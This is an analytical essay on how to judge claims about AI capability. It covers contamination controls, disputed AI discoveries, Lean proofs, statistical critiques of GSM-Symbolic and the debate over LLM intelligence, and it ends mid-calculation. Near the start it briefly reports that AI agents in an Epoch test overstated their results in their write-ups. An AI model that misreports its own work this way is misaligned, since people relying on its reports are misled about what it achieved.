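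### A method the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried to rule out contamination by choosing a recent discovery and testing models that had never been exposed to it. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked AI agents to invent a technique that would improve a model as much, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments.

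GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human technique had raised a score by 20 points, the models would have raised it by 3 points and 0.4 points. The models' write-ups overstated their results, so a reader who relied on them would have overestimated both models.

Two newer models, which already had information about the human technique, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. If Epoch hadn't checked for this, it might have reported a leap in inventiveness. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from this information, because the newer models were probably better at research anyway.

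The test deals well with contamination, but it is less reliable for comparing models with people. Epoch picked a technique that had worked, but many researchers who try to improve training presumably find nothing as good. Epoch didn't report giving a group of researchers the same task and budget, and it had tried only one technique so far.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar control, called a shadow evaluation. The experimenters gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers, so the answers were very unlikely to be in the training data, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. In a study of two such questions, the agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A researcher may prefer her own way of answering the question, though, so it would be better to include some attempts by people and not tell her which were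 which.

### Who did the work?

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a series of repeated DNA sequences that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

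Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases in a huge database of DNA. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates. Anthropic says it narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed the repeats.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. He had used Claude extensively in that research. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre didn't accuse anyone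 of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than Anthropic suggested.

The match between the two findings doesn't tell us much by itself. The agents were looking for the most interesting of the 3,500 candidates, and could have chosen Mestre's for the same reason it caught the Copenhagen team's attention. The match would look suspicious if they had chosen their 20 at random, because any particular candidate would then have had a 0.6 per cent chance of being among them.

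Anthropic could answer Mestre's suspicion by publishing every prompt, the agents' logs, and a record of each choice a person made between candidates. It could also search the training data for his sequences, which would be easier than searching for an idea because a DNA sequence is an exact string of letters. The search might still miss a description of the finding in ordinary words. An outsider with access to the database could give the original prompt to a model whose training ended before Mestre began sharing his work. Mestre also has dated drafts to show, from which others can judge whether the findings are the same.

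The dispute is also about what "high-level direction" includes. Anthropic's biologists chose the enzyme family and the database, and Claude's agents chose the example. We can credit the agents with noticing the repeats and the biologists with knowing where to look, much as we credited Faber's machine with the sounds and the person at the keyboard with the words. Deciding who gets the credit wouldn't tell us what the enzyme does, which Anthropic's researchers hadn't yet found out.

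Some researchers give a fuller account of who did what. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) proves a result in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that every large enough network must contain. According to a note in the paper, a program called AutoMath discovered the proof. The program, which is public, searches for open problems itself, chooses which to attempt, and keeps a ledger of its attempts. Someone who suspects that a person gave it the answer can ask to see the ledger, or run the program and see how it behaves.

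### Hints, missing failures and generous marks

Clever Hans's questioners gave him cues to the right answer, and a written test can contain cues too. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the right answer may tend to be the longest. To find out whether a model is using such cues, we can show it only the answer options, without the questions. With four options, guessing would get about 25 per cent right. If the model gets 60 per cent right, something in the options is giving the answers away. Anyone with the test and access to the model can run this check.

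Research problems can contain hints too. A person who asks a model to prove a statement has told it that the statement is probably true. A stricter examiner would mix true statements with false ones and ask the model to prove or disprove each.

Selective reporting is harder for outsiders to detect. A company that announces ten solved problems may have tried twenty or ten thousand. Feng and colleagues did say how many problems they tried, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include solutions that were already in the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open. Counting only the five apparently new solutions gives 0.7 per cent, but the 700 may include other problems that somebody has already solved.

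The remedy is to fix the list of problems in advance and publish every result. First Proof, a fixed set of research problems for testing AI, has released its referees' reports. Outsiders can do the same with any publicly available model, but they depend on the company when a model is unreleased.

How much the missing failures matter depends on the claim. Luck could explain a few of Mrs Stewart's correct guesses, so we needed to know about her bad days. But a long, correct proof is hardly ever produced by luck, so even one is good evidence that a model can sometimes solve a hard problem, even if it failed at a thousand others. We still need the failures to work out how often the model succeeds and at what cost, and anyone deciding whether to rely on it needs to know both.

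A marker who wants the machine to do well may mark generously. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad certified Google DeepMind's score, while former medallists marked OpenAI's answers. The medallists were surely competent, and the equal scores give no sign that they were lenient. A doubter still has more reason to accept the official marks, since the olympiad's markers don't work for either company. When a company publishes its model's answers, anyone with the necessary knowledge can mark them again.

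The marking criteria can affect a machine's reported success as much as the choice of marker. If Feng and colleagues had counted every technically correct answer as a success, they would have reported 63 successes instead of 13.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write proofs in complete detail, and a small program at its core rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier steps. A writer can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", so readers also look for that word. *From Solvers to Research* reports that an AI system called LeanMarathon formalised seven theorems related to Erdős problems with no "sorry" left in the proofs.

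Such a proof is better evidence than almost any other in the history of capability claims. We had to ask whether Soal was honest and whether a circus manager could have missed a small head movement. But the validity of a Lean proof doesn't depend on whether its author was honest or even human. Anyone with the file and an ordinary computer can check it again, and a person who still doubts the theorem should point to a fault in the checker or in the statement it checked.

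A person still has to read the statement, because Lean can't check whether it says what mathematicians meant. Vaught's conjecture, for example, concerns how many different structures can satisfy a given set of axioms. In one formal version, it says that this number is never strictly between two particular infinite sizes. The continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between those two, so the conjecture follows immediately from it. An AI model could have written a valid proof from that assumption without resolving the real difficulty, so *OpenFrontiers* rejected the problem. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and a specialist can read it without following the proof.

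Lean also can't show whether a proof is original. A program called Aristotle translated GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs of Erdős problems into Lean, but this didn't reveal that Problem 397 had been an olympiad question. Feng and colleagues also discuss what formal checking leaves unsettled. A Lean file looks much the same whether a model wrote it alone or a mathematician told the model what to try at every step. If a company says its model proved a theorem "autonomously", it has met its burden for the theorem once the proof passes, but it still needs to give evidence that the model worked autonomously.

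### Mossel's demands

Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at MIT, thinks that most reports of AI discoveries lack this kind of evidence. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, which he posted in December 2025 and dated January 2026, argues that claims about reasoning and discovery by language models aren't yet scientific. He relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be one that a test could refute. To make such tests possible, Mossel wants researchers to publish

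- the algorithm that trained the model,
- the training data, with an effective tool for searching it,
- the model itself, and
- the full transcript of people's conversations with it.

The transcript should cover every chat that contributed to the result, because some models carry summaries from one chat to the next. If researchers say AI made them more efficient, Mossel also wants to know who worked on the project, how much effort they put in and what resources they used. He complains that reports leave out failed attempts and don't show what the same people could have done without AI. Companies also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment.

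These are reasonable things to ask for, but few claims need all of them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Which of Mossel's demands it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct | The proof, and a check by experts or a computer | None |
| Nobody had published the result | A thorough search of the literature | None |
| The model didn't copy the answer | A search of the training data, or good evidence that the answer wasn't in it | Searchable data, unless the answer is known to be newer than the training |
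| The model worked without help | Every prompt, and every choice people made between answers | Full transcripts |
| The model can do it again | Repeated trials with the same version | Access to the model |
| The model usually succeeds at such problems | The results for a whole list fixed in advance | A record of failures |
| AI made the researchers faster | A comparison with similar work done without it | Details of people, effort and resources |

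Nothing in the table requires the training algorithm. Researchers would need it for a claim about how the model acquired an ability, such as that it learned to multiply without anyone training it on multiplication.

Mossel also overstates his case when he says that these claims can't be refuted. Bloom refuted Weil's claim within days, using only published papers. In principle, one earlier paper is enough to refute a claim that a result is new. Mossel's argument is stronger for the claim that a model didn't copy. Outsiders can make copying less plausible by testing the model on newer material, but they usually can't search its training data for a particular proof.

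Withholding the data doesn't show that a company's model copied anything, but the company, like the Wright brothers, can't complain when careful people don't yet accept its claim. It can still make a smaller claim without releasing any data. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI could truthfully have said that GPT-5 had found ten solutions that the keeper of the list didn't know about.

### Failures need controls too

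A machine's failure can mislead people as easily as its success. In October 2024, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues published *GSM-Symbolic*, a test that many people cited as evidence that language models can't reason. They suspected that some questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 arithmetic problems for schoolchildren, had got into the models' training data. So they took 100 of its questions, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in each question's blanks in 50 ways. This gave them 5,000 new questions that needed the same reasoning as the originals.

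"GSM-Symbolic" tested 25 models on new versions of grade-school math problems, and most did worse than on the originals. A second test added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

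| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

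The drops in the middle column are mostly small, and a score on 100 questions is partly luck. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, its score has a standard deviation of four points, so it could easily score 76 or 84. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared the new scores with it. The statistician Desi Ivanova and her colleagues objected that the original score was uncertain too, and that the differences weren't significant once they allowed for this.

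In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will get every version of it right, so luck shouldn't affect the score. They concede that people make slips but believe slips are extremely rare on such simple questions. They could have tested this by giving the 50 versions to schoolchildren. Without that comparison, they may be overrating people, a mistake Buckner called anthropofabulation.

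Another group, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, repeated the first test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), using 20 of the 25 models and leaving out OpenAI's. Their analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others. Eight models scored significantly differently on the original questions and the new ones. But with 20 models and the usual 5 per cent threshold, we would expect about one significant result by chance. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still showed a significant drop, from 60.0 to 39.7 per cent.

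Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this and decided it didn't matter. But when Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They then asked phi-2 to write a short computer program for each question instead of doing the sums itself. It got 63.0 per cent of the original questions right and 66.6 per cent of the new ones. Phi-2 could evidently work out what to calculate but had been getting the calculation wrong.

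The rerun also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original results. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Google's Gemma-7b fell from 50.0 to 25.6 per cent. Długosz and colleagues got 48.0 and 47.7. They suggest that differences between the two studies may come from changes in the models or small details of the prompts. A simpler explanation for this one may be that somebody entered one model's score for two models, since the original table gives 25.6 per cent on the new questions for both Gemma-7b and a separately tuned version of it.

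None of this shows that the models reasoned well. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the new questions, and the average score across all 20 fell by about five points. If each model had been equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, the chance of at least 19 doing worse would have been about one in 50,000. But the models all answered the same questions, so a single cause could have lowered nearly all their scores. That cause might have been the larger numbers or, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected, contamination. For two models, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

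They didn't repeat the test with irrelevant remarks, where many of the drops were far too large to be luck. As a useful control in that test, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two of the models eight solved examples that each contained an irrelevant remark, and neither improved. This makes it less likely that the models had just assumed that every number in a school problem matters. The test is good evidence that those models were easily distracted, but much weaker evidence about language models in general, since o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested, still got 77.4 per cent right. Anyone who cites the result today should give the models' names and the year, as Mollick does with his impossibility list.

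## If the performance is granted, who must show that the capacity is missing?

In February 2026 four researchers argued in Nature that language models already have human-level intelligence. Their critics mostly accepted that the models had won olympiad medals and passed for human in conversation, but denied that intelligence produced these successes. The two sides disagree about whether to credit the machine with the underlying capacity unless someone shows that it is missing. Checking for copying, hidden help or generous marking can't settle this kind of dispute, because both sides accept the performance.

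### The case from behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way. In their view, no single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates until general intelligence is the best explanation of it.

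Chen and colleagues grade that evidence in three tiers, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the real people for human. The next tier includes winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues say that current models have reached the first two tiers, and that we don't require people to reach the third.

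They also think intelligence doesn't require movement, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They think it doesn't require goals of one's own either, because the Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked. And they don't count slow learning against a machine, because a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year.

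Some philosophers who replied on Daily Nous thought these answers too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition covers almost everything people can do, yet the authors call it a bias to mention tasks that need a body. Will Conner suggested that an intelligent system may have to form new goals when its situation changes, and in the Oracle example the authors merely assert that it needn't. If movement and self-chosen goals are left out, the remaining claim is that models can do most of the mental tasks people set them. That would still be remarkable, but it falls short of the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question itself, because human-level intelligence covers many abilities and a model may have some and lack others.

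### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London whose laboratory studies insects, thinks some sceptics would reject any evidence of this kind. He calls their reasoning the mimicry trap. The sceptic is already sure that a certain kind of thing can't have a capacity. When the thing does what would count as evidence of that capacity in anyone else, the sceptic calls the success imitation and keeps the original opinion. Gilestro finds this reasoning in anthropodenial, in Jefferson's dismissal of Wheatley, and in arguments about AI.

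Each of these steps can be reasonable. Many people who doubted Clever Hans took all three, and they were right. Gilestro places a doubter in the trap only if no possible success would change the doubter's mind, and offers seven tests for recognising this.

| Test | Question for the doubter | Warning sign | Is one failure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | No evidence would | Yes |
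| Invisible absence | Can anyone observe what is missing? | The results match, but an "essence" is absent | Yes |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the system is? | Nothing the system does could matter | Yes |
| Consistency | Would you judge people this way? | Machines face a stricter standard | No |
| Goal-post | Did you drop a test after a machine passed it? | The criteria keep changing | No |
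| Mechanism | Do you object to how it succeeded? | The process alone disqualifies it | No |
| Contamination | Does learning from examples disqualify it? | Training counts against a machine, but education doesn't count against a person | No |

The last four tests need a pattern of failures because a single objection may be sound. A particular exam can be poor, or its answers can be in the training data.

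Gilestro condenses the first three into a challenge. If models kept improving as they have for the past five years, until they matched or exceeded human experts on new problems and could predict their own mistakes, at what point would you concede that this is no longer mimicry? The answer must describe a test that someone could run, and passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. The doubter must choose the test before seeing the results.

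The discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) shows what an acceptable answer might look like. One commenter argued that language models know nothing beyond text, and cited an experiment by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum with several body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter thought this was an engineering problem and expected models to pass within one to three years. If the first commenter agreed to change his opinion when models could correctly label any animal he named, he would satisfy all of Gilestro's conditions. Any normal child can do this, so he wouldn't be asking more of a machine than of a person.

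The challenge is a good one, but a doubter can answer it without naming one decisive result that would make him concede. In our dog example, each controlled success raised the odds by a known factor, and no single test had to settle the matter. A doubter can likewise say how much a given result would change his view. Believers should also say which failures would count against them. Chen and colleagues excuse false statements because people have false memories, and slow learning because a slow learner can still become a master. They should name a failure they wouldn't excuse. Gilestro accepts that believers owe an answer too, and proposes asking which failures would justify withdrawing credit.

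### "It's just a next-token predictor"

People often dismiss a model's success by saying that it is "just" something simple. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this habit "Justaism". *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) uses his term and discusses two versions of the habit.

In the first version, a model can't be thinking because it is just a next-token predictor. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers first train a model to predict the next one in a huge collection of text. Hussain and colleagues reply that we could call people "just next-child producers", since evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants. A simple goal can produce a complicated system. "Next-token predictor" is also out of date as a description, because developers now train models further on people's ratings and on problems with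 checkable answers, although prediction still accounts for most of the training data and computing power.

This comparison refutes the inference, but it doesn't show that models think. A phone keyboard also predicts the next word, and hardly anyone credits it with reasoning. Since "predicts the next word" describes both the keyboard and a model that wins olympiad medals, we can't use that description to tell which of them reasons. A critic would do better to derive a particular limit from how the model works, as we could from the phonograph's furrow, and then show that the model has that limit.

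The second version is that a model is just a machine, and only people can think. Hussain and colleagues accept that this follows if thinking is human by definition, but point out that the same definition would have prevented scientists from studying thought in animals. A more moderate critic might accept that machines could think but demand very strong evidence, because people have credited even simple chatbots with thought. Hussain and colleagues answer that people also tend to exaggerate how special their own minds are. As with animals, neither tendency justifies a heavier burden for one side until we know which is stronger.

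They don't apply the label to everyone who doubts that models think. They exempt researchers who identify particular deficits and philosophers who give a reason why handling the form of language isn't the same as grasping its meaning.

### Form and meaning

The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives such a reason. In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi holds that intelligence requires working with meanings and that language models work only with the form of text, so they have no intelligence. Gilestro calls the argument tautological unless someone supports the second premise with criteria that evidence could overturn. "Tautological" is too harsh, since the conclusion of every valid argument follows from its premises. But he is right that the second premise needs support, and the fact that models learn from text doesn't establish it.

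Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on written sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a second program, called a probe, which accurately recovered the positions of the pieces from the first model's internal activity. Karvonen did the same with a chess model and could also recover checks and pinned pieces. Neither model had been shown a board. Gilestro concedes that a model may represent the board only because doing so helps it predict moves, which falls short of understanding the game. The results still count against the idea that such models track only which symbols tend to follow which.

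Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, agrees with Floridi that computers manipulate symbols without grasping them. He also accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they need to prove. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to show he has found gold, because fool's gold is yellow too. Likewise, a definition that counts any system that does the right tasks as intelligent would include a perfect imitation.

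The objection is fair, but a miner who doubts the definition can test the sample by weighing it, since gold is much denser than pyrite. Feser offers a better definition, under which intelligence means forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one to another. He doesn't describe a way to test a machine for that ability, because he thinks we already know the result. Stage magicians use ordinary methods, so we know without examining any particular trick that it isn't real magic. He says that AI is likewise designed to simulate intelligence by methods that require none. He therefore denies that the two sides are offering rival explanations of the evidence.

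We know enough about sleeves and mirrors to say that they can't make a coin cease to exist. But the two sides disagree about whether computation can produce reasoning, so Feser is open to the same charge of begging the question. He has argued elsewhere, including in his book *Immortal Souls*, for the premise that it can't. Anyone persuaded by those arguments will find the comparison with magic apt, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the premise.

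Feser also treats successes and failures differently. When an AI system makes a revealing mistake, he thinks it shows that the system doesn't understand what it is "saying". When its developers correct the problem, he concludes only that the simulation has become more convincing. But if wrong answers are evidence against understanding, right answers must be evidence for it. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model understands a subject, and an even chance that it will get the next question wrong. If a wrong answer would lower our estimate to 10 per cent, a right one must raise it to 30, because the two possible results have to average 20. Feser can reply that his case rests on the nature of computers and not on their mistakes, but then the mistakes add nothing to his case.

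### How the machine was made

On Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a more moderate defence of looking at the mechanism. He says a large enough look-up table could reply to anything a person typed, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so behaviour alone can't define intelligence. We credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they have human brains, and he regards this as proper evidence, not prejudice. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but she would be right to look harder if she learned that someone had been filling shops with imitation fruit.

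Nobody could build Maudlin's table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible twenty-word messages, roughly the number of atoms in the known universe. Gilestro also points out that a model such as Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, 30 to 100 times less than its training text, so it can't have stored all of it. The model could still have memorised particular facts and test questions.

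Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't affect his conceptual point, and he is right that some imaginable system could give good answers without intelligence. But he adds that language models prove such a system needn't be bigger than the universe, which follows only if we already know that language models aren't intelligent.

His fruit example is a good reason to start with a lower prior probability for a machine than for a person. Gilestro partly agrees. He imagines finding the same model on an alien probe, with no record of how it was made, and thinks many people would then be more willing to call it intelligent. He accepts that a system's origin is real evidence, but asks how much weight it should keep once we have studied what the system does and how it works inside. In the fruit example, the shopper can settle her doubt by cutting the apple open.

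In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues compare two very different things. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and we took the idea of intelligence from them. People designed language models, and we know that they operate by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what they do without appealing to intelligence. To establish that a machine has general intelligence, he would want evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

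No machine could supply such evidence just by working well, because if its behaviour didn't fit the mechanism, engineers would conclude that they had described the mechanism wrongly. The rule would also be awkward to apply to people. If neuroscientists one day explained everything we say in terms of brain cells, we would have a sufficient explanation that doesn't mention intelligence, but we would still call people intelligent. A complete account of a calculator's circuits is compatible with the claim that the calculator adds, because it explains how the calculator does so.

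"It predicts tokens" also explains much less than the furrow in the foil does. Vannacci accepts that the complexity of these models makes it hard to retrace how they reach an answer. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems. A critic who offers the mechanism as a rival explanation should show that it would produce the successes without the capacity.

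### A property that makes no difference

Some doubters accept everything a model does, and everything researchers find inside it, but say that it lacks "real" understanding. Gilestro uses Bayes' rule to object to this. Let *E* be the missing essence and *D* all the evidence about a system's behaviour and mechanism. If *E* has no observable effects, then

P(*D* | *E*) = P(*D* | not *E*).

The likelihood ratio is one, so the evidence doesn't change our opinion about *E*. Nobody can discover that a model lacks such an essence. Electrons are invisible too, but unlike this essence, they affect what we observe. Gilestro compares the essence to vital force, which biologists once used to explain life, and appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need.

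Under the same equation, no one can discover that a model has the essence. Gilestro can leave *E* out because he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, and *E* adds nothing to that ability. Someone who means more by "intelligence" may still believe in *E*, but can't present the belief as a conclusion from the evidence. Gilestro treats consciousness as a separate question, so his argument doesn't show that a model has experiences.

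He takes doubters seriously when they name something that evidence could bear on. They may say that a model's words have no connection to seeing and acting, that the model has no goals of its own, or that it follows the norms of language without recognising them as norms. Others doubt that the tests measure intelligence at all. He finds no fault with a reader who accepts that models achieve goals flexibly, but is undecided about one of these further questions and says what would settle it.

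Gilestro's conclusion about the burden of proof is therefore limited. He thinks it was once reasonable to presume that artificial systems lacked intelligence, but not after the recent evidence. On his view, someone who now denies that language models have any intelligence is making an empirical claim and owes evidence for it. He admits that this is his most contestable claim, and he doesn't say that the evidence proves models intelligent. If the old presumption has gone, both sides must give reasons, as Dare and Kingsbury recommend for any inquiry.

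### Similar choices by different means

If a system could match people's behaviour without working as they do, the match is weaker evidence that it works like a person. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it the "ascription fallacy" to conclude that a machine works like a person because it behaves like one. They were responding to claims about Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on more than ten million choices people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues, who trained it, presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

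Da Pelo and colleagues focused on one of these experiments. The player chooses between two rockets, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then between two aliens, who may have treasure. The chance of treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning. The researchers wanted to know how well a system could predict real players' choices. Its score for each choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the player's actual choice, so lower scores are better. We can turn an average score back into a typical probability.

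| System | Average score | Typical probability given to the player's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' learning equations | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 | 50% |

The five models between Centaur and the equations had none of Centaur's special training. Da Pelo and colleagues instead gave them information about the game's rewards, and they came close to Centaur, although four of the five did significantly worse. The comparison is rough because the researchers estimated these models' probabilities by repeating each question 150 times, whereas they took Centaur's directly from the model. When they retested two of the models without the results of the current round, the scores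 worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than a coin flip. Anyone would struggle to predict a player's next choice without knowing what the last one had won.

This is good evidence against inferring from Centaur's score that its training gave it a human way of thinking. But it doesn't show that a system without cognition can match Centaur, because the five rivals are language models too, and whether language models have cognition is the point in dispute. The psychologists' equations are a better comparison, because nobody supposes that they think. They have five adjustable numbers and come within about six percentage points of Centaur, so a high score on this task requires very little.

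Da Pelo and colleagues also score how closely a system's workings match theories of human cognition. Centaur gets 0.42 out of 1. It loses marks because it can't see or move, because it doesn't adjust itself after each reward as people are thought to do, and because its memory isn't limited to three or four items. These are sensible standards for a theory of how people think, but they are less useful for judging whether a machine can reason, since a person who could hold thirty items in mind would also lose marks.

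Both sides cite another experiment, in which Loru and colleagues asked six language models and a group of non-experts to judge how reliable various news sources were. Gilestro reports that the models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time while the people did no better than chance, yet the researchers described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge. He regards this as a double standard. Walter Quattrociocchi (who took part in the study), Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus emphasise in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people often withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, whereas the models gave confident answers even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

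The models were better at picking the experts' answer but seem to have been worse at recognising when nobody should be sure. Their accuracy is good evidence that they can classify news sources. Anyone who claims that the models also weigh evidence as a careful reader does has to explain the misplaced confidence.

### Does a high score show generality?

Marcus and his co-authors have a broader complaint. They accept that models do well on benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare them, but deny that this shows general intelligence. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and companies train their models to do well on it. An older chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and the judges' gullibility.

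We can infer a person's general ability from an exam because human abilities tend to come together. A student who can solve an olympiad problem can almost certainly tell which end of a possum has the ears, so examiners don't need to test that. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, someone who claims that a machine has general intelligence must test many more abilities than an examiner would test in a student. Judging people and machines by the same standard, as Chen and colleagues ask, would then mislead us, because the same exam result is weaker evidence of generality in a machine.

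Marcus and his co-authors support their complaint with evidence of varying quality. In one medical study they cite, models kept giving accurate answers when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the test. This is strong evidence against the benchmark, since we would suspect an exam if a doctor could reach the right diagnosis without the key information. They also cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is much weaker evidence, both because it is a forecast and because firms can be slow to use a capable new tool.

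They also discount models' solutions to Erdős problems, because the techniques were mostly known and some of the problems were obscure. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is not an Erdős problem and was never obscure. But its refutation in October 2026 supports only a claim about mathematics, and they are right that generality needs separate evidence.

They also accuse the other side of changing the criteria. They say that artificial general intelligence originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, and that people later weakened it to mean high scores or economic usefulness. They rely on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Gilestro bases his own definition on the same work and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

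Part of the explanation is that they may be judging different systems. Marcus and his co-authors complain that language models have no lasting goals and depend on people to set up their tasks. Gilestro makes his strongest claims only for complete systems that include memory, tools and feedback, and very few for a model that has had only its first training. A commenter on Leiter Reports doubted that there is any single "it" to call intelligent, since one company's software may be running thousands of conversations at once, and put the burden on Chen and colleagues to show that there is. They could meet that burden by naming a version of the model, along with its tools and instructions, then testing that combination and attributing the results to it.

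### Changing the test

Gilestro credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." It describes the AI effect, in which people treat a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it. Gilestro's examples are chess, the board game Go, professional exams and the mathematical olympiad. Chen and colleagues similarly criticise "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". The complaint predates computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes eighteenth- and nineteenth-century critics who objected that scientists could always adjust a hypothesis about unobservable things to fit any data.

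But people who change a test may have learned something. Chess seemed a good test of general intelligence because the people who played it well could do many other things. Then Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but it couldn't do those other things. Anyone could confirm this without a theory of the mind, so it was reasonable to conclude that a machine can play excellent chess without general intelligence.

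It would be different if the critic's only reason for dropping a test were that a machine had passed it. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine has some capacity, and an 80 per cent chance that his test for it is sound. A machine with the capacity would pass nine times in ten. A machine without it would pass a sound test only 1 per cent of the time, but a poor test half the time. The machine passes, and there are three possible reasons:

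- It has the capacity: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- It lacks the capacity, and the test was poor: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09.
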